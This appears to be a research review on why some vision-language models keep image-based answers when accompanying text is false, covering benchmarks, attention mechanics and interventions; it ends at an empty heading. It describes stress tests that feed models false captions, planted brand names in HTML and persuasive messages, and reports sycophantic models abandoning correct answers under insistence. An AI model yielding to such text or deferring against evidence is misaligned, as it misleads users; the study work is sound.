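# Does the balance of attention between image and text explain why some multimodal models resist misleading text?

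## What happens in a vision-language model when the image and the text disagree?

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. People use such models to read scanned documents, answer questions about charts and check whether web pages are genuine. In most of these uses, the image comes with text, such as a caption, the HTML behind a screenshot or a passage retrieved by a search tool. When that text is wrong, some models still give the answer that the image supports, while others switch to the answer in the text. One possible explanation for this difference is attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different parts of its input.

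In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a test of this behaviour from ordinary questions about pictures. One item pairs a picture of a pizza with the question "What green veggie is on the pizza", to which the correct answer is pepper. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write two short descriptions to go with the picture. One is true and mentions green pepper slices. The other is false: "The pizza has green broccoli florets on one of its sections." Another version of the item adds an unrelated Wikipedia passage about the schooling of a Kentucky politician. The researchers ask the model for a single word or phrase and warn it, just before the added text, that the text may contain errors.

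A model that answers "pepper" from the picture alone is robust to misleading text on this item if it still answers "pepper" when the false sentence is added, and text-following if it changes to "broccoli". To measure which source a model follows, Deng and colleagues ask it each question three times, with the image only, with the text only, and with both. They then count only the items on which the image-only and text-only answers differ. Otherwise, a model that had mistaken the pepper for broccoli from the start would look as if the sentence had misled it. The ten models in the study differed widely in how often they followed the text.

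Two explanations of why some models resist misleading text concern attention. The balance explanation is that robust models divide their attention evenly between image and text, while text-following models give too much to the text. On this account, if the picture shows a pepper and the text says "broccoli", a balanced model takes in enough of the image to outweigh the word. The inattention explanation is that robust models attend little to long text, whether true or false, so an error in it doesn't affect their answers, but a correct hint in the same place wouldn't either.

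The two accounts differ on what happens between the input and the answer, so a model that answers "pepper" fits both, and this item alone cannot separate them. The item suits the first account better than the second, inattention to long text, because the false sentence is only eleven words long. Inattention could matter more in a case such as the web-page part of the same benchmark, where the accompanying HTML runs to as many as 5,000 characters.

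### How the input becomes one sequence

*Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time* (Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi, 2026) describes the three-part design that most current open models use. A visual encoder converts the image into a series of vectors (lists of numbers) that represent patches of the picture. A projector then translates those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model, also called the decoder, receives the translated vectors and the text as a single sequence of tokens. A text token is a word or a piece of a word, and an image token is one of the projector's vectors. The decoder applies the same operations to both.

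Besides the picture and the question, the line contains markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends, and it may contain a system prompt, which holds the developer's general instructions. The order varies. Gupta and colleagues gave LLaVA-OneVision, an open model family, the image first, then the accompanying text, then the instruction. They gave Qwen2.5-VL, a family from Alibaba, the system prompt first, then the text and the instruction, then the image. An instruction takes tens of tokens, while an image can take several thousand, so in the pizza item a dozen or so tokens about broccoli may sit beside far more image tokens. "Even" attention could therefore mean equal totals or equal amounts per token, which are very different.

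The order of image and text matters because these decoders use a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. If the image comes first, the words of the question can pick up information from it. If the image comes last, the image tokens can instead pick up information from the text, so the tokens representing the pizza may already carry some trace of the word "broccoli" before the model produces any answer.

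### One attention head, step by step

Attention heads move information between tokens. Each token has a state, a vector that holds what the model has computed about it so far. A head multiplies this state by each of three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. Queries and keys determine how strongly one token draws on another, and values carry the content that moves between them.

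The head first compares the query of token *i* with the key of each token *j* that the mask allows. The comparison is a dot product, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. The head divides it by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in a key, so that scores do not grow merely because the vectors are long:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

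αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ), where m runs over all positions from 1 to i

Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights for token *i* add up to 1. The head's output for token *i* is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, where j runs over the same positions

As an invented example, suppose the last token of the prompt attends to only three others: an image token that covers the pepper, with a score of 2; the word "broccoli", with a score of 3; and a marker at the start of the prompt, with a score of 1. (For simplicity, this leaves out the last token's attention to itself.) Softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. A token that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times as much weight, so modest differences in score can produce lopsided attention. Because the weights must sum to 1, anything that raises the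 weight on "broccoli" lowers the total weight on the other two tokens.

The output also depends on the value vectors. If the value vector of "broccoli" were close to zero in this head, it would add almost nothing to the output despite its weight of 0.67.

A model has many layers, each with many heads that work in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, so one can put nearly all its weight on the image while another in the same layer puts nearly all of its weight on the text. The layer merges the heads' outputs, adds the result to the token's state, and passes the sum through another network that handles each token separately. The next layer repeats the process on the updated states. A full record of attention for one step therefore has an entry for every layer, head and pair of tokens. A single figure for "the attention to the image" summarises that record. Gupta and colleagues, for instance,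 sum over the image tokens and average over all heads and layers.

### How information reaches the answer

After the last layer, the model converts the state of the last token in the sequence into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and picks the next token from those probabilities. When the prompt asks for one word, this first prediction almost fully determines the answer, though the word may span several tokens. In one of Gupta and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-VL produced "peaches" as "pe" and "aches". For a longer answer, the model appends each new token to the sequence and repeats the calculation, so the position that predicts the next token keeps moving. Researchers can avoid this complication by studying short answers. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, treat the last input position as the place where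 the model predicts its answer, and trace what flows into it from the image and from the words.

The attention weights from the last prompt token do not fully show how much the image or the text affects the answer, because information can pass through other tokens in earlier layers. When the image comes before the text, the word "veggie" in the question may attend in an early layer to the image tokens that cover the pepper, which adds information about the pepper to the word's state. In a later layer, the last token may attend to "veggie" and pick up that information without placing any weight on the image tokens.

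The error can also reach the last token indirectly. If the false sentence comes before the question, "veggie" can pick up "broccoli" from it and pass it on. A low attention weight between the last token and a long text is therefore weak support for the inattention explanation, because it would rule out only the direct route. The balance explanation has a similar problem, since an even split at the last token is little evidence of how earlier tokens have already mixed image and text information.

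Experiments can block these routes one at a time. *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) compares three blocks. The first stops the answer tokens from drawing on the image but leaves the path through the question open. The second stops the question from drawing on the image but leaves the direct path open. The third does both. Gupta and colleagues make a similar distinction between "lazy" blocking, which cuts the link between part of the input and the token the model is currently producing, and "total" blocking, which cuts the links from that part to every later token. Total blocking is the relevant comparison for testing whether a wrong sentence had any influence, because lazy blocking can leave the answer unchanged if the information has already moved to other tokens.

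### Observing attention and intervening on it

To study how a model handles conflicting image and text, researchers can record its attention weights during a normal run and compare them with its answers. They can also change something inside the model during a run and see whether the answer changes.

Observation is the easier of the two, but it requires access to the model's internals. Outside researchers can do it for open models such as LLaVA and Qwen but not for GPT-4o or Claude, which were also among the ten models Deng and colleagues tested. It is also slow, because the fastest attention software never stores the full table of attention weights.

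The larger limit is that attention weights alone can't show why a model gives the right answer. If models that keep "pepper" do put more weight on the image, the extra weight might cause the right answer. But a better visual encoder could produce both. Or the early layers might settle on "pepper", which then leads heads in later layers to put more weight on the pepper in the picture.

An intervention separates these possibilities by holding the input fixed and altering one internal quantity. Three kinds are common in this literature.

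In an **attention knockout**, researchers block attention from one group of tokens to another and measure how the output changes. Kaduri and colleagues add the block to the causal mask, before softmax, so the remaining weights increase to keep the total at 1. In the invented example above, knocking out "broccoli" raises the weight on the pepper from 0.24 to 0.73. If the answer then changes to "pepper", both the loss of the word and the extra weight on the image could have contributed.

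**Activation patching** copies an internal state from one run of a model into another to test whether the copied state changes the answer. In the pizza example, a researcher could run the model once with the true sentence and once with the false one, copy the state of a single token at a single layer from the first run into the second, and check whether the answer changes from "broccoli" back to "pepper". This is simplest when the two inputs line up word for word, as the pizza sentences do because Deng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to give the false description a structure similar to the true one.

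**Attention boosting** multiplies the weights on a chosen group of tokens by a constant, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. Because of the rescaling, the boosted weights grow by less than the constant. In the example, doubling the weight on the pepper raises it from 0.24 to only 0.39, and "broccoli" still has more, at 0.53. Boosting is the most direct test of whether more attention to the image can make a text-following model resist misleading text. Even if it clearly worked, it would not prove that other models are already robust because they attend more to the image.

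## Which models keep their answers when the text is wrong, and what else sets them apart?

When Deng and colleagues added false descriptions to ordinary photographs, one of the ten models they tested lost no accuracy and another lost almost two-thirds of its accuracy. Their 5,500 questions came from four tasks: everyday photographs, scanned documents, visual mathematics problems and identifying the brand behind a web page. The table shows the results for the 1,000 questions about photographs. The last column covers only items on which a model's image-only and text-only answers differed. Of the answers that matched either one, it gives the share that matched the text-only answer.

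| Model | Correct with image alone (%) | With true text (%) | With false text (%) | Text preference with false text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 67 | 78 | 68 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 89 | 71 | 27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70 | 87 | 52 | 52 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76 | 89 | 49 | 59 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86 | 93 | 51 | 29 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83 | 93 | 43 | 68 |
| Claude Haiku | 50 | 83 | 26 | 83 |
| Phi3.5 | 76 | 91 | 35 | 74 |
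| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 81 | 94 | 38 | 74 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79 | 92 | 29 | 86 |

Claude Sonnet held steady against misleading text even though eight of the other nine models answered more questions correctly from the picture alone. Qwen2-VL-7B had the best score without text but lost about 41% of it when given a false description. Its text preference was only 29%, which suggests that many of its new errors matched neither the picture nor the description. Because a model can lose correct answers without following the text, ranking models by lost accuracy can give a different order from ranking them by text preference.

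The robust models still used the text. True descriptions raised Claude Sonnet's accuracy by 11 points. When its image-only and text-only answers conflicted, it chose the text's answer about half the time if the text was true and about a tenth of the time if it was false. In the same kind of conflict, LLaVA-NeXT-7B chose the text's answer about 86% of the time, whether the text was true or false. Confidence may explain part of Claude Sonnet's selectivity. When a true description contradicts a model's reading of the picture, that reading is usually wrong, and a model is probably less sure of its wrong readings. The descriptions are short, so these results are weak evidence of how Claude Sonnet would treat a long document.

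The web-page task, which uses longer text, produced a different ranking. Deng and colleagues inserted an invented brand name, such as "MobrisPremier", into the page's HTML. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet were unaffected, Qwen2-VL-7B fell only from 90% to 86%, and Molmo-7B-D fell from 87% to 41%. The contradiction is weaker than in the photograph task because the rest of the HTML can still contain the real brand. In the researchers' example, the false line comes just before text that names Adobe. Long text could also lower accuracy without stating a wrong answer. When the researchers replaced the HTML with random sentences from Wikipedia, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy dropped from 79% to 16%.

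On photographs, by contrast, random Wikipedia passages lowered no model's score by more than about three points. The researchers then used a keyword search to find passages that resembled the question but had nothing to do with the picture. Models followed the text more often when it matched the question more closely. A model that ignores a long irrelevant passage may therefore still follow a long passage that is false.

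### Persuasion, and why ability is a poor guide

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, tested how models respond when the false text is an argument addressed to them. They started with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs, many of which also need some general knowledge, and kept the 920 that all eleven models answered correctly. Every model therefore starts at 100% on the resulting benchmark, ConText-VQA, so a later mistake can't simply mean that the question was too hard for that model.

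For each question, the researchers chose a plausible wrong option and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, write messages arguing for it. They used four strategies: repeating the claim, arguing from supposed visual details, claiming expertise and appealing to emotion. For a photograph of a bird in flight, the repetition message repeats the claim that the bird is sitting, while the message based on supposed visual details gives folded wings and the absence of motion blur as evidence.

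A single misleading message cut average accuracy by 48.2 points. GPT-4o-mini still gave the correct answer 16.3% of the time, and Gemini-2.5-Pro did so 84.6% of the time. Three further rounds of persuasion lowered average accuracy from about 52% to about 41%, so most of the drop came from the first message. Gemini-2.5-Pro ranked first, but its ranking is hard to interpret because the same model wrote the misleading messages.

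Counting right and wrong answers also misses some of the effect, because a model can move a long way towards the text without changing its answer. The researchers tracked the probability that InternVL3-8B, an open model, gave to each option. Among the questions on which it resisted, the share where it had more than 99% confidence in the correct option fell from 84.9% at the start to 38.8% after four rounds.

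Zhang and colleagues conclude that strong initial ability does not necessarily bring robustness. Their clearest example is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which answered 86.7% of the original 2,000 questions correctly but kept only 18.3% of its answers after four rounds. GPT-4o had almost the same initial score, 86.4%, and kept 66.5%. Across all eleven models, the published scores for ability and robustness do have a correlation of about 0.58, largely because some of the weakest models also changed their answers easily. But initial ability explains little of the difference in robustness among the eight models that scored above 86% at the start, since their initial scores lie within six points of one another and their final scores range from 18% to 79%.

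*SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) found a similar gap between ability and robustness in newer models. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest combined scores, about 72 to 73, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, 39. This benchmark puts the misleading words, such as the name of a wrong place, inside the picture, so they reach the language model as image tokens. A model could therefore pay close attention to the image and still take in the error, and splitting attention evenly between image and text tokens would not obviously prevent this.

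The wording of ConText-VQA fits the balance explanation, but the study did not test it. Zhang and colleagues write that robust models should "effectively balance evidence from multiple modalities", and they suggest that a warning to check the image may help weaker models redirect their attention. They recorded answers and output probabilities but did not measure attention, and they leave the internal causes to future work. Their results show that models differ greatly, but not whether balance or inattention explains the difference.

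### The same model can resist in one task and give way in another

A model's robustness often varies across tasks, which we might not expect if it came from a fixed way of dividing attention between image and text. *Mixed Signals* (Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka, 2025) tested five models on pairs of images and texts that led to different answers. In one task, the model has to decide whether two points in a network are connected, given a drawing of the network and a matrix that lists its connections. The other tasks involve the shape of a function, the roots of a polynomial, science questions and the positions of objects in a photograph. The study counted only items that a model had answered correctly when image and text agreed.

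Pezeshkpour and colleagues subtracted the percentage of answers that followed the text from the percentage that followed the image. The result ranged from +56.8 to −85.1 points, depending on the task and the model. GPT-4o followed the image more often in four of the five tasks, but followed the text more often when it had to judge the shape of a function. Deng and colleagues had described a general "blind faith in text", but these results show that the description doesn't fit every model and task. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) also reports exceptions, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision, which tended to follow the image.

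Difficulty explains some of the variation. Models tended to follow the text on easy items and the image on hard ones. For networks with 32 or more connections, most models relied on the image alone. For polynomials, they favoured the text for straight lines and moved sharply towards the plot once the degree reached two. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues asked each model which source would be easier to use, the stronger models usually named the one they had followed.

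These tests partly confound difficulty with text length, though. In the function task, the researchers measured difficulty by the number of characters in the formula. The stronger models relied on the formula less as it grew longer. Inattention to the text would produce that pattern, but there is a simpler explanation, which is that long formulas are hard to work with and the plot is not. Separating the two explanations would require long text that is easy to read.

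False text can lower one model's accuracy and raise another's, according to *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026). The study used 499 AI-generated pictures of scenes that defy common sense, and 499 ordinary photographs as a control. For the strange pictures, Lai and Huang added a false sentence that supported the answer one would expect in a normal scene. With that sentence, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 26.3% to 7.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 8.6% to 52.3%. The other four models also improved.

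Lai and Huang suggest that a false sentence can help some models by hinting at what to look for, even when they reject its claim. Some of the gain may instead come from a difference in the prompts, because only the version with text told the models to give priority to the image. True sentences also had mixed effects, raising Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy by 20.7 points but lowering GPT-5.1's by 8.4. The losses are harder to interpret because the researchers had not separately checked the true sentences with human readers.

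GPT-5.1's poor result also depended on which model wrote the text. Gemini 3 Flash had written the original false sentences. When Lai and Huang had GPT-4o write new ones for 100 of the strange pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0%. A robustness score thus describes how a model handled one kind of text on one kind of image, and attention measured on other inputs may not explain it.

GPT-5.1 could also extract more from the pictures than it did when it scored 7.9%. Lai and Huang had it describe each picture before it saw the false sentence, then choose between its description and the sentence in a second step. Accuracy rose to 84.2%. With the same two steps, it reached only 63.7% when it could already see the sentence while writing the description. So for this model, it mattered whether the text was present while it interpreted the image. The effect varied in size across the other models, and Kimi-K2.5,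 an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did better when it saw the sentence from the start.

### Other differences that could make a model robust

Even if the models that resist false text share an attention pattern, they may also share other traits, any of which could be the reason they keep their answers.

#### Size

Larger versions of a model usually resist misleading text better. In the LLaVA-NeXT family, text preference under false text fell from 86% at 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 68% at 34 billion. On ConText-VQA, average accuracy after one message was 42% for the 1-billion-parameter version of InternVL3, 61% for the 2-billion version and 65% for the 8-billion version. The gains shrink as models grow and can reverse. On SIGNPOST-Bench, the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL did better than the 30-billion version on the original pictures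 (42.8 against 38.9) but worse on those with misleading text (25.5 against 29.0). Because size often affects resistance, a comparison of attention between a large robust model and a small fragile one would need to rule out size as the cause of the difference in robustness.

#### Training data

Deng and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that text bias comes from an imbalance in the training data. Suppose that a model trains on N text-only examples and M examples that combine image and text. With simplified notation, their theorem puts these upper limits on the model's expected error, or loss, on new examples of each kind:

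text-only loss ≲ ε_text + [M / (N + M)] · ε_cross + g

image-and-text loss ≲ ε_multi + [N / (N + M)] · ε_cross + g

The first term in each line is the lowest loss that any setting of the model's parameters could reach on that kind of data. ε_cross is the largest gap, over all possible settings, between the losses on the two kinds of data. The last term, g, shrinks as the total amount of data grows. (The symbol ≲ means "at most", apart from constants and minor factors.)

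With nine text-only examples for every combined one, ε_cross has a weight of 0.1 in the limit on text-only loss and 0.9 in the limit on image-and-text loss. Vision-language models build on language models already trained on huge amounts of text, so N is usually much larger than M. The paper concludes that such models may handle text better than combinations of image and text, and may favour text for that reason.

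This is a reason to suspect the training data, but it is far from proof. A higher upper limit on the loss does not mean that the actual loss is higher, and a higher loss on image-and-text examples does not mean that a model will side with the text when the two conflict. The theorem also treats training as a single run on pooled data, whereas developers commonly start from a finished language model. Deng and colleagues do not compare the ratio of N to M across their ten models, so the argument may help explain why text bias is common, but it does not explain why Claude Sonnet has so much less of it than LLaVA-NeXT.

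The fine-tuning experiment is stronger evidence that training matters. LLaVA-NeXT-7B was trained on 1,000 extra examples, divided evenly between text-only questions, ordinary image questions, and image questions with true, false or irrelevant text. Its accuracy with false text rose from 29% to 71%, but fell by about two points on images alone and five points with true text. Qwen2-VL-7B improved from 51% to 83% with false text. Without the text-only examples, fine-tuning could make a model reject text indiscriminately. The inattention explanation describes similar behaviour, but here it resulted from the choice of training examples.

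In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) found that misleading descriptions sharply reduced the performance of 15 models on visual tasks. They then fine-tuned several models on clean and altered versions of the same items, penalizing different answers to the two versions. This training also improved robustness, and did so across model families. We can't tell from better answers alone whether such training changes where a model attends or what it does with the information afterwards.

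#### Confidence in the image

Deng and colleagues estimated a model's confidence from the probability it gave its own answer, once with the image alone and once with the text alone. Models tended to keep the image answer when they were confident about the image and unsure about the text, and to switch to the text answer when the reverse was true. When they were unsure about both, they often gave a third answer. A better visual encoder could therefore make a model more robust by raising its confidence in the image answer, even if its language model divided attention between image and text exactly as before.

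It also means following the text is not always a fault. A model that can't read a blurred label may be right to rely on a clear description of it, so *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) judges each model against the strength of its own evidence from the image.

However, the greater clarity of the text probably doesn't fully explain why models rely on it. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) tested ten models that accept video, audio and text. It used objects and events, such as a barking dog, that people could recognise 93% to 95% of the time from any one source alone. Replacing the text with a description of something else lowered the models' accuracy by 19.5 points on average, compared with 6.1 points for replacing the video. Sources that are equally clear to people may not be equally clear to a model, but the difference between the two drops is large.

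#### Token order

Deng and colleagues changed only the order of the input to Phi3.5, a small open model from Microsoft. Text preference was higher when the text came before the image, whether the text was true, false or irrelevant. Size and training can't explain the difference, because the model stayed the same. The causal mask may be part of the reason, since it lets image tokens attend to the text only when the text comes first. If developers or researchers use different input orders for different models, some of the apparent difference between the models may come from the order.

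#### Deference to users

Some models may give up a correct answer because a user wants them to, which researchers call sycophancy. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) cites earlier work in which vision-language models revised correct answers under user pressure. GPT-4o seems to do this on ConText-VQA. It still answered correctly 80% to 87% of the time after messages that argued from visual details, claimed expertise or appealed to emotion, but only 26% of the time after messages that simply insisted on the wrong answer. Insistence adds no evidence about the picture, so the drop is hard to explain as a failure to weigh image against text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong training to follow instructions is responsible, although the insistent messages were also shorter than the others.

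The results for GPT-4o mini are consistent with this. It kept about 74% of its accuracy when Deng and colleagues added false descriptions of photographs and warned it that the descriptions might contain errors. On ConText-VQA, which presented the false claims as persuasive messages, it kept 16% of its correct answers. The two tests use different questions and formats, so the gap can't be attributed to deference alone. Instructions to rely on the image helped only somewhat. A reminder to check the picture raised GPT-4o mini's average on ConText-VQA from 16% to 23%, and in Deng and colleagues' tests, an instruction to focus on the image raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with false text from 29% to 34%.

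A comparison of two versions of Qwen3-VL suggests that later training, in which developers teach a model how to respond to people, can greatly affect how often it adopts false text. Lai and Huang note that the Instruct and Thinking versions share a base model. On the strange pictures, the Instruct version adopted the false sentence 14% of the time and the Thinking version 54% of the time. The Thinking version also reasons at length before it answers, so later training is not the only difference. But the two versions have the same size and base model, which is true of few comparisons between robust and fragile models.

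## What exactly do the two explanations say about attention?

Researchers have to decide which attention weights to add up before they can test either explanation. The claim that a model divides its attention evenly between image and text could refer to many different sums, and a model can be balanced by one sum but not by another. The choice of sum can even change which of two models puts more of its attention on text.

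### Total attention and attention per token

The simplest way to measure the balance is to add up the attention that goes to each kind of token. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) does this for the last input token at each layer. It averages the attention weights over all heads, then sums them separately over the image tokens and the text tokens. By this measure, a model is balanced if the two sums are about equal.

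Dividing each sum by the number of tokens gives a very different measure. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, use it to define a Modality Dominance Index:

MDI = (A_T / |T|) / (A_O / |O|)

A_T is the total attention that the model's output tokens pay to the text in the input, and |T| is the number of text tokens. A_O and |O| are the same quantities for the non-text input, which here is the image. If the index is 1, the average text token and the average image token get the same attention, and if it is above 1, the average text token gets more.

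Wu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images from many academic subjects. In the model's last two layers, text received 0.456 of the attention and the image 0.544, a nearly even split. But the average input had 118.6 text tokens and 3,584 image tokens, so the average text token received about 0.0038 of the attention (0.456 / 118.6), roughly 25 times as much as the average image token, which received about 0.00015 (0.544 / 3,584).

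The paper gives an index of 33.10 for these layers, rather than 25, because it averages in a different order. The figure of 25 comes from dividing the average total attention by the average number of tokens. Wu and colleagues calculate the attention per token for each question and then average the results, which gives more weight to questions with little text. Suppose text receives 0.45 of the attention in each of two prompts, one with 40 text tokens and one with 200. The attention per token is 0.01125 in the first and 0.00225 in the second, an average of 0.00675. Dividing 0.45 by the average length of 120 gives 0.00375. Both methods are legitimate, but index values from two studies are comparable only if both averaged in the same way.

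Total attention and attention per token can also move in opposite directions. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, text received about 5% of the attention in the first two layers, 35% in the middle two and 46% in the last two, so the totals approach balance in deeper layers. Over the same layers, the index rises from 2.26 to 21.12 to 33.10, so attention per token moves further from balance.

The two measures also rank the models differently. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave text 0.716 of the attention in its last two layers, so by total attention it favoured text more than Qwen2.5-VL-7B did. But its index was 15.63, less than half of Qwen's, largely because it represents an image with 576 tokens rather than Qwen's 3,584. If only one of these models resisted misleading text, the choice of measure would determine whether it was also the more balanced one.

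The number of image tokens is partly a design choice. LLaVA turns a 336 by 336 pixel image into 576 tokens and a 672 by 672 pixel image into 2,304 (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*). If the total attention to the image stayed the same, the larger image would quadruple the index without moving any attention from image to text.

Wu and colleagues changed the index in the other direction by removing 90% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens and keeping those that the visual encoder had attended to most. The index fell from 15.63 to 3.46, but accuracy barely changed, from 33.23% to 33.70%. Deleting tokens at random lowered the index about as much, to 3.49, and accuracy dropped to 30.29%. So the index can change a great deal with almost no change in accuracy, and two versions of a model with nearly the same index can differ in accuracy. The researchers treat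 the index as a diagnostic statistic, not as a measure of how much each source matters to the answer.

Equal attention per token would also be an odd definition of balance. If every token in the Qwen example received the same attention, the image would get about 97% of the total. Comparing the total attention on the image with the total on the text fits the balance explanation better, because that explanation is about whether the image outweighs the text, and a head adds up the contributions of all the tokens it attends to.

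Totals don't show where in the image the attention goes. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied questions about small details in large pictures. The relevant object covered 0.3% to 0.4% of the image tokens, or roughly 10 to 13 of the 3,300 that Qwen3-VL uses for such a picture. A model could therefore give half its attention to the image and almost none to the object.

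### Where to count the system prompt

Dividing the input into image and text also requires deciding how to count the system prompt. It is text, but it is usually unrelated to the question, and it can receive more attention than the rest of the input.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues measured attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B with 1,000 pairs of images and texts. Image tokens made up 64% of the input on average. In the first two layers, an image token received about half as much attention as a token of the system prompt. In the other 30 layers, the system prompt took 85% of all attention, and each of its tokens received 472 times as much as an image token.

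Later studies found similar patterns in other models. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) reports that LLaVA and Idefics2 models gave the most attention to the opening stretch of text at every layer. Zhang, Martin and colleagues measured attention to single tokens in ten open models. In the seven models whose layers can all attend to the whole input, one token at or near the start received 49% to 77% of the attention from the question. The other three belong to Google's Gemma 4 family, in which most layers can attend only to a window of nearby tokens. In the Gemma layers that could attend to the start of the prompt, the token that received the most attention got 10% to 22%.

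This token is an attention sink, which draws a lot of attention but contributes little content. In the Qwen3-VL models it is the first token of the sequence, and in InternVL3-8B it is a line break in the system prompt. The 85% that Chen, Zhao and colleagues found may therefore have had little to do with the system prompt's instructions.

How a study classifies the sink can determine whether a model counts as balanced. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the sink took 74% of the attention from the question. Suppose the other 26% was split equally between the image and the rest of the text. The model is then balanced if the sink is excluded, but the split is 87% text to 13% image if the sink counts as text. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (Chen, Chakka and colleagues, 2025) reports that text received 81.29% of all attention in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that also takes video and sound. The paper gives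 no separate figure for the system prompt, so the 81.29% could reflect a strong preference for the words of the question or mostly a sink.

Leaving out the system prompt is the better choice for comparing an image with a misleading text, but it doesn't show how much attention the two receive in total. A model that gives 40% of its attention to each has the same ratio as a model that gives 5% to each. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, found evidence that the amount can matter. In the last eight layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, they moved all the attention on the system prompt to the image and the text in proportion to what each already had, which does not in itself change the ratio between them.

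The answers still changed. On HallusionBench, a set of yes/no questions about images, accuracy rose from 45.6% to 53.3%, and the share of "yes" answers fell from 90% to 60%, closer to the correct share of 42%. Removing the system prompt's attention without reassigning it had almost no effect. So on this benchmark, something other than the ratio of image to text attention affected the answers. The result may not apply widely, because the questions did not test misleading text and the same transfer barely changed the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B.

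### Which layers, which tokens and which numbers

Attention averaged over layers can look evenly split between image and text even when no single layer splits it evenly. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026) measured attention per token from the end of the prompt to a set of worked examples, each with an image and some text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B favoured the text of the examples at every layer, while Gemma-3-12B switched back and forth between layers that favoured text and layers that favoured images. Averaging over heads creates the same problem. If half of a model's heads give 90% of their attention to the image and the other half give it 10%, the average is 50%, although no head divides its attention evenly. This matters if a few layers or heads determine the answer, because the average over all of them would then be a poor measure of how those few divide their attention.

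Studies also differ in which tokens' attention they measure. *Process then Retrieve* uses the last token of the input; Zhang, Martin and colleagues use the tokens of the question; and Wu and colleagues use the tokens the model generates. In Wu and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-VL-7B generated an average of 208 tokens per question, so Qwen2.5-VL-7B's index measures attention from a whole explanation, including many words that had no bearing on which answer the model chose.

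Some figures compare the scores that a model computes before softmax turns them into attention weights. *Look on Demand* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-VL-8B, the average score for text was about 2.5 times the average score for image tokens. Softmax depends on the differences between scores, not their ratios, so this does not mean that text got 2.5 times as much attention. For example, scores of 5 and 2 have a ratio of 2.5, and scores of 4 and 1 have a ratio of 4. Both pairs differ by 3, so in both cases the higher-scoring token gets about 20 times the weight of the other.

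### When "attention" means behaviour

Some researchers write about attention when they have measured only the models' answers. In *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced ISEval, a benchmark of mostly mathematical questions with errors planted in the text. They write that Gemini 2.5 Pro "allocates 63.42% of its attention to vision" when image and text conflict. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is a closed model, as the paper notes, so the figure can't come from its attention weights.

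The number is a "Modality Trust Preference Score", which Yang and colleagues calculate from the model's answers. They had another model, OpenAI's o3, label each answer as based on the image, based on the text or unclear, and they checked its evaluations by hand. The score has two parts:

P_V = N_V / N and P_T = N_T / N

N_V is the number of answers labelled as image-based, N_T is the number labelled as text-based, and N is the number of questions on which image and text conflict. Four types of error count as conflicts, with 300 questions each, so N is 1,200. Gemini's 63.42% therefore corresponds to 761 answers that o3 labelled as image-based. o3 labelled another 426 as text-based, and 13 were unclear.

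The score has problems even as a measure of behaviour. The instructions for o3 contain the false premise and the model's answer but not the image, so o3 had to infer what the image showed. One of the four types of error also isn't a conflict in the ordinary sense, because the question just leaves out a fact needed to answer it. For example, it might ask for the area of a rectangle and give only the ratio of its sides. The instructions for writing these questions require that the image not supply the missing fact either, so it is hard to see what an image-based answer would be.

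Yang and colleagues also say that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 balance visual and textual information. But by this measure, a model that splits evenly sides with the faulty text about half the time. InternVL3-38B had the most even split, with 46.92% for the image and 48.83% for the text. It pointed out the error without prompting on only 1.92% of the conflicting questions, compared with 16.17% for Gemini.

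The balance explanation therefore predicts very uneven answers. If even attention makes a model robust, the model should follow the image almost every time the image is right. *The Illusion of Grounding* also applies the idea of balance to behaviour. It infers from Qwen2-VL's answers that the model weighs text and image almost equally, at a ratio of 0.937.

### What each explanation predicts

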